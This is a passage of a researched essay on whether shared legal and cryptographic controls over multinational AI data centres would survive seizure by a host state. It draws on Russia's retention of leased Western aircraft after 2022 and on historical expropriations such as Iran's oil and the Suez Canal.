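# Do Legal and Cryptographic Controls on AI Survive Seizure by Whoever Holds the Hardware?

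## Why might possession of AI hardware beat the right to control it?

Legal and cryptographic controls on AI set out who may use a system and who must agree first. Legal controls work through contracts, shareholder votes or government licences. Cryptographic controls split digital keys among several parties so that none can unlock the system alone. Researchers have proposed both kinds for the most powerful AI systems, including systems that several countries would own together. But the hardware sits in a building on some country's territory, and the people who hold that building may decide to ignore the rules.

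### Title, custody and compute

An AI model consists of its *model weights*, a very long list of numbers that developers adjust during training. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. *Compute* is the computing capacity for training and running models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, developers of the leading models were already using clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

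Proposals for controlling AI often focus on AI chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives four reasons: large numbers of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies make them. Ideas and software lack most of these properties.

*Title* is legal ownership. *Custody* is physical possession of a thing together with the ability to keep others away from it. One party usually has both, but leasing separates them. An airline has custody of a leased plane while the leasing company has title, which is how Russia came to keep Western-owned aircraft in 2022. A customer with neither can still rent computing time over the internet and train a model on chips in a country where the customer has no office or staff. In November 2026 the US government issued rules to restrict this kind of remote access to advanced American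 chips, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will be penalized, Trump says* (2026).

The *host state* is the state where the hardware stands, and the *home state* is the state where its owner or operator is based. Both have a basis in international law for giving orders about a data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, explain that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad (the nationality principle). A data centre that an American company runs in Norway is therefore subject to claims by two governments. The researchers warn that neither claim amounts to control. Whether a government can obtain data or restrict the use of the chips in practice depends on its enforcement power, the company's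 cooperation and agreements between the states.

An *authorization scheme* is a formal rule about who must approve an action, backed by law, contract, votes or cryptographic keys. Examples include a company's voting shares and a treaty that requires several governments to agree before anyone trains a larger model.

### Why people want to share control

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a case for a shared project. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, and argues that one project should have at least a short monopoly on developing it. Without close rivals, the project could slow down at dangerous moments and more easily protect its model weights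 from theft.

The same monopoly could put enormous power in a few hands. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario, which it labels speculative, in which the first project to build vastly superhuman AI could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It therefore calls for no single country to end up in control. Designers turn to authorization schemes to keep the capability in one place while many parties decide how it is used. Smaller countries have their own reason to want this, because a partnership could let its members preserve their sovereignty, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

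In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes using company law to govern AGI, with people and governments around the world buying voting shares in the companies that develop it. He points out that a project nationalized by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He favours property rights partly because they are well entrenched and may prove more reliable than a newly invented scheme.

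Bostrom's main worry is *expropriation*, a state's taking of private or foreign property, which is called *nationalization* when the state becomes the owner. He thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to it than defence contractors because they might earn windfall profits and become central to national security, while employing few people for their size and being blamed for job losses elsewhere. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a review of objections to his model, includes the further doubt that strong property rights do not hold everywhere, with China as the example.

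Security concerns, like the wish for a monopoly, push toward state custody of AI hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A government that helps will probably want its own guards and cleared staff at the site, so protecting the weights from foreign theft also brings that government closer to custody of the hardware.

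### The custody argument

Suppose that five countries share a data centre of 100,000 chips, located in one of them. A treaty gives ownership to a joint organisation in which each member has one vote. Major decisions, such as training a more capable model, releasing the weights or opening the system to a member's armed forces, need four of the five votes. The host needs three partners to pass a major decision, while the other four members can pass one without it, but the host then sends soldiers to seize the data centre.

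The custody argument explains why the votes may stop mattering at that point:

1. An authorization scheme constrains a party only if someone can enforce it against that party.
2. The party in custody of the hardware can keep the enforcers away from it.
3. So the scheme binds the party in custody only while that party chooses to comply.

Premise 1 rests on the gap between making a valid decision and carrying it out. The four other members can meet the same evening and vote to shut down the data centre. Their vote fully complies with the treaty, but someone at the site still has to cut the power, and the people there now take orders from an army officer.

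Premise 2 rests on a property of physical things. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists "excludability" among the features that make compute a good point for regulation, meaning that whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. A cloud company can use that property to cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and a host government can use it to cut off its partners. If the host takes the chips, the other four can no longer use them, but if it copies the model weights, which are data, the other four still have any copies they kept elsewhere.

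If the argument's premises hold, the scheme is exactly as strong against the host as the host's own reasons to comply. This does not imply that a host will seize anything, and states follow many rules that nobody could force on them. But the host's reasons to comply may weaken when its partners most need them. Bostrom expects governance structures to come under great strain as AGI approaches, in part because the stakes become extraordinarily high. People who design shared projects add safeguards against a host that takes over the data centres, although Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves enforcement to future work.

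### Where each protection meets the argument

The possibility of punishment is an objection to premise 2. Soldiers can keep inspectors out of a building, but they cannot stop foreign courts and trading partners from acting against the host's bank accounts, exports and companies abroad. Bostrom mentions one version, in which other governments retaliate by seizing project assets on their own territory. Punishment doesn't give anyone back the use of the 100,000 chips. It makes the choice in line 3 worse for the host, so its effect depends on how much loss the host will accept.

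Remote disablement, which means making a device unusable from a distance, also challenges premise 2. The other members might send a command that shuts the chips down, or withhold a signed message that the chips need to keep running, so enforcers would not have to enter the data centre. But this gives power to whoever controls the switch, most likely chip makers and their governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes the objection that remote disablement and location locks would concentrate control in a small number of chip-producing states, at present chiefly the United States. If the host of the five-country data centre were itself the chip-producing state, the seizer could end up controlling the switch.

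Encryption challenges premise 1. If the members split the key to the model weights among themselves, and the host has too few pieces to rebuild it, the host cannot read the weights. No enforcer has to act on the day of the seizure, because the key is already split. But encryption protects only the model, so a host that has or can download another model could still run it on all 100,000 chips.

Obsolescence makes the conclusion less important without refuting either premise. Chips break down and newer ones overtake them, so the freedom a host gains by escaping the scheme becomes less valuable each year unless the host can buy or make replacements.

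Location decides who the "party in custody" is. The five members could build in the country with the least to gain from a seizure, or spread the chips over several countries so that no host holds all of them. Some politicians already treat location as control. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. He also left it unclear whether "take" meant seizing the buildings, using their chips or attracting the investment. Each meaning calls for a different remedy. For example, a ban on remote customers would not stop soldiers from seizing a building.

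### What a seizer needs

In the five-country case, the host needs five things to turn the chips it has seized into a working AI system, and it may have only some of them on the first day.

| Need | Why it matters | Position of the host after the soldiers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Training needs thousands of them working together, so the connections between them matter too. | It has them, unless someone damaged or disabled them first. |
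| Electricity and cooling | Without either, the chips cannot run. | It probably controls the grid and water supply, but may lack spare parts for the cooling system. |
| Staff | Specialists run the cluster, find faults and replace parts. | Foreign staff may leave. Local staff may refuse. |
| Software and updates | The chips need drivers, management software and fixes for faults and security holes. | It has the versions on site, while the suppliers can withhold later ones. |
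| A readable model | The chips only compute; the weights make them an AI system. | This depends on encryption and on whether it has a model of its own. |

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe, decide and act on the infrastructure. Cruzes writes as a network engineer, and most of his evidence concerns power and heat. Large AI data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. The five-country site would need 100 to 200 megawatts if each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking. In practice, air alone cannot cool a rack (a cabinet of servers) that draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, so operators turn to liquid cooling. Cruzes concludes that hardware without enough power or cooling is unusable.

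These demands are hardest to meet for a seizer who is not the host. Someone who carried the chips across a border would need another site with the same power, cooling and network capacity. Cruzes notes that grids and cooling plants take much longer to build than servers take to install. The host can leave everything where it is, so its harder problems are likely to be staff, software and the model.

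The list also applies only to a seizer who wants to use the system. A host that only wants to stop its partners from using it needs none of the five, because it can cut the power and post a guard. Remote disablement and encryption don't help against such a host, since both make the system unusable, which is what the host wants.

### Four meanings of "survive"

People who ask whether a scheme survives seizure may have any of four outcomes in mind:

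1. The scheme prevents the seizure. The host looks at the likely losses, or at how little it could do with the data centre, and keeps its soldiers at home.
2. The scheme prevents use afterwards. The soldiers go in, but the chips will not run or the model stays unreadable.
3. The scheme limits how long use lasts. The host runs the data centre until permissions lapse, parts run out or newer chips elsewhere leave it behind.
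4. The scheme secures compensation. The host keeps the data centre, and the other four members eventually recover money for it.

A scheme can succeed in one sense and fail in the others. A treaty with a good arbitration clause might bring full payment ten years later without ever interrupting the host's use. A chip that stops after three months without a new permission would meet the third test, though whether three months is short depends on what the host can do in that time. Forethought's note on an international project suggests that being able to pause for even a few months during very rapid AI progress could be hugely valuable. By the same reasoning, a few months of use without the other four votes could be worth a great deal to the host.

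Compensation suits members who joined as investors, but it doesn't replace what a member loses if it joined to prevent any single country from controlling the system. The host can pay the full price of 100,000 chips without restoring that member's vote.

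## What happened when Russia kept its leased Western aircraft?

In February 2022, Russian airlines were flying several hundred Airbus, Boeing and Embraer aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. Western sanctions then required those companies to end the leases, and the Russian government forbade the airlines to return the aircraft. Most of them are still in Russia. As in the five-country data centre, the owners were abroad and the machines were in a country whose government wanted to keep them.

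### The owners' protections

An aircraft lessor buys planes and rents them to airlines, usually for several years. If the airline breaks the terms, the lessor can end the lease and order the airline to ground the plane.

Lessors also had leverage because many of the leased aircraft in Russia were registered in Bermuda, a British territory. To fly legally, an airliner needs a certificate of airworthiness from the country where it is registered, so a lessor could turn to a regulator outside Russia.

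The lessors also had rights under the Cape Town Convention of 2001, which Russia had joined. If a customer defaults, the convention allows the lessor to take the aircraft back, end its registration and export it.

Lessors also had insurance in case all of this failed. Mondaq's *Double Trouble*, by lawyers for AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, describes two layers of cover. Airlines had to buy the first from Russian insurers, who passed most of the risk to reinsurers, largely in London. A "cut-through" clause let the lessor claim from those reinsurers directly. Lessors bought the second layer themselves, to pay if the first did not. Both layers had an all-risks part and a war-risks part, covered by different insurers.

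### Four weeks in February and March 2022

*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the London judgment on the lessors' claims against their own insurers, gives the fullest account of what followed.

| Date (2022) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 February | Russia invades Ukraine. The US restricts exports of aircraft and parts to Russia. The EU bans their supply and gives existing leases until 28 March to end. |
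| 26 February | The Russian transport ministry meets the airlines and directs the state-controlled Aeroflot group to keep its Western aircraft. |
| 1 March | Britain imposes a similar ban, with no period for winding down leases. |
| 2–12 March | Lessors send the airlines termination notices and demand their aircraft. |
| 5 March | Russia's aviation agency recommends that airlines stop flying foreign-registered leased aircraft abroad, citing the risk of arrest. |
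| 10 March | Government Resolution 311 takes effect and bans the export of aircraft and engines. |
| 12 March | Bermuda announces that it has suspended the airworthiness certificates of aircraft operating in Russia. |
| 14 March | President Putin signs a law that lets Russia register foreign-leased aircraft and certify them itself. |
| 19 March | The government adopts Resolutions 411 and 412, on registering the aircraft and performing the leases. |
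| 22 March | Transport minister Vitaly Savelyev tells a parliamentary committee that Russia has transferred almost 800 aircraft to its own register. |

Under Resolution 411, an airline could register a plane in Russia without the lessor's consent and without proof that the plane had left its old register. The suspension of the Bermudan certificates therefore had little effect inside Russia. The planes still worked without the certificates, and Russian law replaced the missing permission two days after Bermuda's announcement. If "survive" means preventing use after a seizure, this protection failed almost immediately on domestic routes, though it still had some effect abroad.

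Savelyev's figure of almost 800 is higher than most other counts. A June 2022 government programme put the number of passenger aircraft leased from foreign companies at about 700, and Savelyev later said that the lessors had wanted 595 back. The Insider's *Правительство разрешит российским авиакомпаниям еще два года пользоваться иностранными самолетами*, citing the Russian business daily Vedomosti, puts the number of foreign-leased aircraft in February 2022 at 515, of which 407 remained. The counts probably cover different sets of aircraft, so a percentage calculated by combining them would be unreliable.

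Savelyev was also inconsistent about what Russia had done. In March 2022 he said Western workshops would keep any of the planes sent to them for servicing, because "we took someone else's property". In June he said Russia had expropriated nothing, since the airlines were still paying rent. They paid in roubles into special accounts in Russia, and lessors cannot use that money while sanctions last.

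Some airlines wanted to return their aircraft but couldn't get permission. S7, Russia's largest private airline, asked the ministry to let it return at least its newest Airbus jets, the A320neo family. According to a call note of 3 March that Butcher accepted as accurate, an S7 manager said these were of little use without support from the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney. The ministry refused. AirBridgeCargo, a freight airline that stopped flying in March 2022, applied that May to return its whole fleet of 18, including three planes owned by its controlling shareholder's leasing companies. It didn't get permission either, and in September it told one lessor that the government wanted something in return.

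The airlines had the planes, but the state decided whether they could leave Russia. Customs officers were to enforce the export ban with support from the border service and the National Guard. AirBridgeCargo's case shows that a state may keep machines that nobody is using.

If "survive" means preventing the seizure, the protections failed because Russia depended on the aircraft and the lessors had little leverage. Foreign-made aircraft carried about 95% of Russian passenger traffic, according to the June 2022 programme, and Savelyev told the committee that handing them over would leave the country without aviation. The lessors could threaten to stop doing business with Russian airlines, but sanctions had already made them stop. Butcher found that many airlines worried about losing the lessors' goodwill because they hoped to lease from them again, but the state made the final decision and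 had less reason to care.

### Which aircraft got out

On 22 March 2022 Savelyev said that Russia had lost 78 aircraft abroad. A year later he gave the number as 75, about a quarter of which had been undergoing maintenance abroad. These are his own figures, but the court record shows in detail how some of the recoveries worked.

AerCap tracked its planes. When one left Russian airspace, AerCap ended the lease, if it had not already done so, and obtained a letter from the registry confirming that the certificate was suspended. It sent the termination notice and the letter to the aviation authority at the destination and asked it to ground the plane. The suspension had no effect in Russia, but it could still get a plane grounded elsewhere, such as in Istanbul.

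In practice the method depended on the airline's cooperation. AerCap never got an aircraft back without it, except for one plane that Turkey stopped from leaving on 2 March. It recovered 18 aircraft from three charter airlines with Turkish connections. One of them, Azur Air, told AerCap that after landing in Egypt it would pull some circuit plugs and report a technical fault, so that AerCap could have the plane arrested. This worked, but Russia put pressure on Egypt, and AerCap did not get the aircraft until after a meeting with the Egyptian aviation minister in October. Another lessor, Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE), recovered a plane in Mexico City on 9 March after the airline suggested the location.

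Aviation authorities in the Dominican Republic and Egypt let several other planes leave despite AerCap's requests. The clearest failure came later in Sri Lanka, where an Aeroflot plane landed on 2 June 2022 and AerCap obtained a court order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened to withdraw an arrangement for oil and gas exports to Sri Lanka, and Aeroflot announced that it would end its flights to the country. The plane flew home four days later. A third country can therefore enforce the owner's rights only if it is willing to accept such retaliation.

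Between the export ban and the judgment of June 2025, Russia allowed the return of four aircraft. Two were S7's Boeing 737 MAX jets, a type that Russia did not allow to fly. Their return took eight months of paperwork. AirBridgeCargo returned the other two in March 2024 to lessors in the Bank of China's aviation group, probably because Russia counts China as a friendly country.

The Cape Town Convention did not help the lessors in Russia, although Russia's constitution ranks international obligations above government resolutions. Nobody brought a case on that basis. Butcher found that no airline would have dared to, and that a Russian court would have rejected the claim. He relied partly on expert evidence that the courts have weak independence in matters of state interest, and partly on the legal grounds a Russian judge would have had for rejecting it. The Russian court could have pointed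 out that Resolution 311 was temporary and allowed for export permits, or held that ending a lease because of Western sanctions offended Russian public policy, in which case the lessor's treaty rights would never have arisen.

Russian courts have since acted against claims in other countries too. Prime's *Иск к "Согазу" на 62 миллиона запретили рассматривать в Англии* (2026) reports that a Moscow court barred three lessors and financiers from continuing an English case in which they sought $62 million from the Russian insurer Sogaz and the airline over two Boeing 737s. The order does not bind an English judge, but a company with assets in Russia has reason to take it seriously.

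### Who paid for the loss

The lessors could not get the planes back, so they claimed on their insurance. According to the High Court's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the London trial lasted five months, involved over 50 barristers, and concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for more than $4.5 billion.

The lessors had clearly lost the use of the planes, but the parties disputed what caused the loss and when it happened. The all-risks insurers had to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers had to pay if the Russian government had stopped the aircraft from leaving. Mr Justice Butcher found that the government had caused the loss, so the lessors could recover from their war-risks insurers. He also held that EU and US sanctions did not prevent payment.

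He dated the loss to 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect. His test was whether the owners had more likely than not lost possession permanently. In the first two weeks recovery was uncertain, because planes were still getting out and the war might have ended quickly. After 10 March recovery was unlikely, because there was a formal ban and little prospect that sanctions would end.

The date mattered because war-risks insurers can end cover at short notice when a war starts. Mondaq's *Notices Of Review Or Cancellation*, also by AerCap's lawyers, describes notices that insurers sent to some lessors around the time of the invasion to end their cover for Russia early. A loss after the cutoff might have gone uninsured. Butcher held that cover could still apply if an event that took hold before the cutoff caused the loss, a principle lawyers call the "grip of the peril". An owner with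 similar insurance on a data centre abroad would face the same problem, since cover may lapse just as a seizure becomes likely.

The ruling put AerCap in line for more than $1 billion, among the largest sums that English courts have ever awarded, according to The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026). Travel Extra's *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* reports that, of this, Fidelis has paid AerCap $240 million and Chubb has paid $57.6 million.

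But the litigation continues. The Court of Appeal has let the war-risks insurers appeal on all their grounds, according to *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026) by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which acts for AerCap. The insurers argue, among other things, that Butcher should have asked whether the lessors had more than a "mere chance" of recovery, and that he should have assessed the loss as of June 2022. By April 2026 the court had ordered a five-day hearing but had not set a date. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes a further London trial about the first layer of insurance, the policies the airlines had bought. The reinsurers in that trial argue that Russian law bars lessors from claiming against them directly.

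Lessors also received payments from Russia. Between August and December 2023, AerCap received about $1.3 billion in six settlements with Russian airlines and an insurer. DAE received about $119 million in a settlement over its planes at Aeroflot. In these deals, according to Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании просят продлить особый режим эксплуатации зарубежных самолетов* (2025), title passes to NLK-Finance, a state leasing company, which rents the plane back to the airline. In return, the lessor drops its claims under the lease and the insurance policies.

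The Russian state put about 300 billion roubles from its National Wealth Fund into such deals until the money ran out at the start of 2024, according to Expert's *Минтранс предложил продлить особый режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов*. Since then airlines have used their own or borrowed money. They have settled for about half of the 407 aircraft that remained, including 131 by the Aeroflot group and more than 50 by S7.

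Russia paid for planes it already had mainly because legal title still counts abroad. Without a settlement, an airline cannot safely fly a plane on international routes, because the former owner could have it seized at a foreign airport. The owners' rights therefore kept part of their value outside Russia, though they were almost worthless inside it.

If "survive" means that lessors get compensated, the protections did fairly well. Lessors own planes to earn money, so money can make up for losing one. But the first Russian settlements came only about 17 months after the ban, and the London judgment came after 39 months. The London money comes from Western insurers, so it costs the Russian state nothing directly. Insurers who pay can take over the lessor's claims against Russian airlines, but then they face the same Russian courts.

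Sanctions also interfered with one of the lessors' protections. Some lessors held letters of credit, under which a bank promises to pay if the airline doesn't. The Russian bank Sberbank had issued them, and UniCredit's London branch had confirmed them. UniCredit refused to pay because British sanctions covered anything connected with supplying aircraft to Russia. Solicitors Journal's *UniCredit v Constitution Aircraft Leasing* reports that the UK Supreme Court agreed in 2026 that payment had been unlawful until the bank had licences, which came in October 2022. By then the lessors were owed about $69 million. Any plan that relies on sanctions to punish a seizure should check whether they would also block the victims' remedies.

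Russian owners have also been hurt by not having custody of their aircraft. In 2022 the British airline easyJet ended its leases on six Airbus planes from an Irish subsidiary of Russia's State Transport Leasing Company and left them in Cyprus and Madrid. The subsidiary, now in liquidation, is suing easyJet for at least $72 million. It says the planes were not maintained, and that the three in Cyprus were in such poor condition that they sold for at least $32.5 million less than expected. EasyJet has said it will defend the claim in full.

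### What the planes were worth to Russia

Russia kept its airlines running by keeping the planes. The airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, down from 111 million in 2021. The government also spent 174 billion roubles supporting aviation in 2022. In September of that year Putin asked how much longer the planes would fly: "one year, two, three?" The government expected in its programme that at least 70% of the foreign fleet would stay operational until the end of 2025.

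The best public evidence on how the fleet has held up is *Великий почин*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant that used flight-tracking data to count idle aircraft on 28 June 2026. At 11 airlines that carry more than 90% of Russia's passengers, 130 of 673 aircraft (19.3%) were not flying. The newspaper's industry sources put the normal summer figure at up to 10%. After more than four years without official support from the makers, about four in five planes were still in use.

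The 673 aircraft include the seized planes, but also planes that the airlines owned before the war, planes that Russian companies have bought since, and Russian-built planes. About 75% of Russia's commercial fleet was built in the United States, the EU or Canada, according to Radio Svoboda's *У российских авиакомпаний этим летом простаивает почти 20% парка*. Of the idle aircraft, 24 are Superjets, Russian regional jets with an imported engine. Leaving out the Superjets changes the idle share little, because Kommersant's airline figures imply that about 21% of them and about 19% of all other aircraft were idle.

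The average hides large differences between airlines:

| Airline | Idle | Fleet | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pobeda (Aeroflot group) | 0 | 42 | 0% |
| Aeroflot | 7 | 171 | 4% |
| Rossiya (Aeroflot group) | 30 | 136 | 22% |
| Ural Airlines | 10 | 51 | 20% |
| S7 | 33 | 104 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 12 | 27 | 44% |
| Azur Air | 17 | 23 | 74% |

Azur Air's figure follows an inspection by the aviation regulator, so it partly measures how strictly officials looked.

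Much of the rest depends on the type of aircraft. At S7, 32 of the 33 idle planes belong to the A320neo family, which the airline had asked to return in March 2022. Kommersant attributes the groundings to engine problems. Ural Airlines has grounded all eight of its A321neos and Smartavia both of its A320neos, while three of Aeroflot's six are idle. Together these make up at least 45 of the 130. Sanctions may not be the whole explanation, since defects in Pratt & Whitney's engines for this family have also grounded planes in other countries, but airlines there can send their engines to the maker's workshops. Pobeda flies only Boeing 737s, and all of them were in service.

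These differences illustrate *support dependence*, a machine's need for parts, updates and specialists that only its maker or a few others can supply. It varies even between planes of the same size. The newer jets burn less fuel, but their engines need more support from the manufacturer. If AI hardware followed the same pattern, the most advanced equipment would fail first after a seizure. But chips have few moving parts, so they may not follow it.

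Russian airlines have several ways to make up for the missing support. Resolution 412 lets them repair the planes to Russian standards without the makers' approval or original parts. They also buy parts second-hand, although Kommersant's sources say this is harder for long-haul planes, of which there are fewer worldwide. All three of Utair's Boeing 767s were idle, as were six of Rossiya's eight 747s.

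Airlines can also get parts by dismantling planes. Before the invasion, Aeroflot representatives told AerCap that if sanctions came, the airline would probably strip some aircraft to service others. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this has happened, because a plane being slowly stripped looks the same on a flight tracker as one waiting for repair. An airline that dismantles planes can keep the rest flying for years and then lose many of them within a short time. Kommersant's sources expect the fleet to shrink faster from 2027.

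Other signs point to a shortage. Russia asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Ekonomichna Pravda's *Санкційний лізинг* reports that airlines are bringing old Soviet-designed planes out of storage, and that Russia must retire 109 foreign aircraft by 2030 because it cannot fully maintain them.

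The safety data are poor. Ekonomichna Pravda reports that incidents involving Russian airlines' planes rose about fourfold in 2025, but it does not define an incident or say who counted them. The figure may be right, and it would fit with poor maintenance, but it is not enough on its own to show that the seized planes have become more dangerous.

If "survive" means limiting how long a seizer can use what it took, the aircraft's dependence on outside support worked only partially and slowly. A host that lost the same share of the 100,000 chips in the shared data centre would still have about 80,000 working after four years. Chips that old may no longer be wanted, but age matters much less for airliners, which stay useful for decades.

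The owners still had their best chance of recovering an aircraft when it flew abroad. For most of March 2022 the aircraft in the London case flew abroad only to four Central Asian countries. Flights to Belarus resumed at the end of the month, followed by flights to Sri Lanka in May, Iran and Armenia in September, and Turkey in January 2023. Aircraft not covered by a settlement still risk arrest in any country willing to defy Russia. Vedomosti's *Правительство продлит особый режим эксплуатации иностранных самолетов* (2026) reports a draft decree that would let airlines keep the aircraft until the end of 2028, and the insurance manager whom Expert quotes thinks it unrealistic to settle every claim by then. A data centre never has to travel abroad, so the owners of seized chips would not have even this chance to recover them. They would need another source of pressure, such as the host's need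 to import spare parts and replacement chips.

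## How have contracts fared when host states nationalized foreign property?

The aircraft lessors could at least hope that a plane would land in another country, but an oilfield, a refinery or a canal never moves. In 1971 Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described how this affects a contract and called the effect the *obsolescing bargain*.

### Why bargaining power passes to the host

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise Vernon's idea in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a company invests, it can threaten to build somewhere else, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has paid for the plant, it loses that threat, its assets become hostages, and bargaining power shifts to the host, even though the contract's wording hasn't changed.

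Venezuela's Orinoco Belt followed this pattern. Oil was cheap in the 1990s, and the government offered foreign companies a 1% royalty if they built plants to upgrade its very heavy crude. By 2004 the plants were running and oil prices were rising. The government raised the royalty to about 17%, then to a third in 2006, and in 2007 it demanded majority ownership.

A foreign company's bargaining power over its host state declines faster in some industries than in others. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concludes that it declines very slowly where technology keeps changing and production is spread across countries, and that the company may even gain power over time. A state that seizes an oilfield has what it wanted, but one that seizes a factory still needs the next product, which the company designs elsewhere. Data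 centres have features of both, since the building cannot move but the chips go out of date.

### How often governments have taken foreign property

Kobrin also built the standard count of expropriations in developing countries, which Michael Minor later extended. They counted "acts", where an act is one government forcing owners out of any number of firms in one industry in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that they did not count firms because Peru's seizure of one huge oil company and Sri Lanka's seizure of 233 tea estates are hardly comparable firm by firm.

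On this measure there were roughly 140 acts in the 1960s and 420 in the 1970s, with a peak of 83 in 1975. Between 1980 and 1992 there were at most a few dozen. The number rose again from the mid-1990s, mostly in mining and oil, but stayed far below its 1970s level.

Kennedy attributes 374 of the 598 acts between 1960 and 1985 to 28 of the more than 300 governments that held power in the 79 countries he studied. Most of the 28 had come to power by force, in countries where foreigners owned the important industries. Their leaders often regarded contracts signed by the previous government as worthless. This is a problem for any agreement meant to last decades, because the government that has to honour it may never have wanted it.

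Kennedy reports four reasons that Kobrin gave for the decline:

- By 1976 governments had already nationalized almost all the foreign mines and oilfields.
- Colonial rule was further in the past.
- Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they had less need to own them.
- Indebted countries needed foreign capital.

Two of these reasons can reverse. A country that sells its oil company to foreigners has something to nationalize again, and a country that pays off its debts needs foreign capital less.

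Researchers disagree about what leads governments to expropriate property. Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, tried to reproduce an earlier finding that internal conflict leads to expropriation, but conflict explained only 6.5% of the variation between countries. He thinks economic trouble matters more. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics*, studied minerals and found no link between expropriation and economic crises. In his data, governments took mines when prices were high, and democracies did so more often than other governments. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the economic measure behind Minor's argument is unstable export earnings, which occur in booms as well as slumps.

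Kennedy warned in 1992 that expropriation could return if privatization put foreigners back in charge of sensitive industries, and Argentina was one of his two examples. Minor thought a new wave of expropriations unlikely, and none came, but Kennedy's warning proved right about Argentina. The country privatized its oil company, YPF, in 1993, the Spanish company Repsol bought control in 1999, and Argentina took it back in 2012.

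### Iran and Suez

Owners who cannot remove a plant can still withdraw its staff. Western owners tried this twice in the 1950s, with opposite results.

In 1951 Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held most of the shares. The company ran the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, and had trained few Iranians for its senior technical posts. Its British staff had all left by October. Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery running for the home market, but Iran could hardly export anything. The company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and in 1952 the British authorities in Aden detained a tanker carrying some. The other large oil companies, which owned most of the world's tankers, stayed away and pumped more oil in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Iran's output fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 10 million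 in 1952.

In August 1953 a coup backed by American and British intelligence removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. The next year a consortium of Western companies took over the oil industry and agreed to share the profits equally with Iran. Anglo-Iranian, which took the name British Petroleum that December, got 40% and American companies got another 40%. Iran's national company still nominally owned the oilfields and the refinery, but the foreign companies controlled them.

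Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. The company was based in Paris and most of its shareholders were French, though the British government held about 44% of the shares. Only about 40 of the roughly 200 pilots who guided ships through the canal were Egyptian. In September most of the foreign pilots walked out with the company's encouragement, and the British and French governments expected traffic to stop. Egypt hired replacements from Greece, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and elsewhere and had its own pilots work longer hours. Ships kept moving at close to the normal rate.

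Israel, Britain and France then invaded. Egypt sank ships to block the canal, and the United States put financial pressure on Britain until it withdrew. The canal reopened in April 1957 under Egyptian management. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders about 28 million Egyptian pounds in instalments.

Three things made the difference:

- **Skills.** A trained ship's officer could learn to take vessels through a canal without locks in weeks. Running the world's largest refinery took many kinds of specialist, and Iran had too few of them.
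- **Buyers.** Shipowners had to come to Egypt or sail around Africa. Oil buyers could go to Kuwait.
- **Force.** The United States helped to overthrow Mossadegh but opposed the invasion of Egypt.

The boycott probably hurt Iran more than the loss of staff, because Iran had little reason to restore output it could not sell. By the time Iraq nationalized its main oilfields in 1972, the large companies had lost control of the market, and Iraq found buyers in France and the Soviet bloc.

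A government that seizes a data centre to run AI models for itself needs no buyers, so its former partners would have to rely on withholding staff, software and parts.

### From an award to money

Investors know about the obsolescing bargain, so they ask for protection before they build. Many states have signed investment treaties, which promise compensation for expropriation and let investors take claims to arbitrators instead of the host's courts. Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group. ICSID's member states must treat its monetary awards like final judgments of their own courts.

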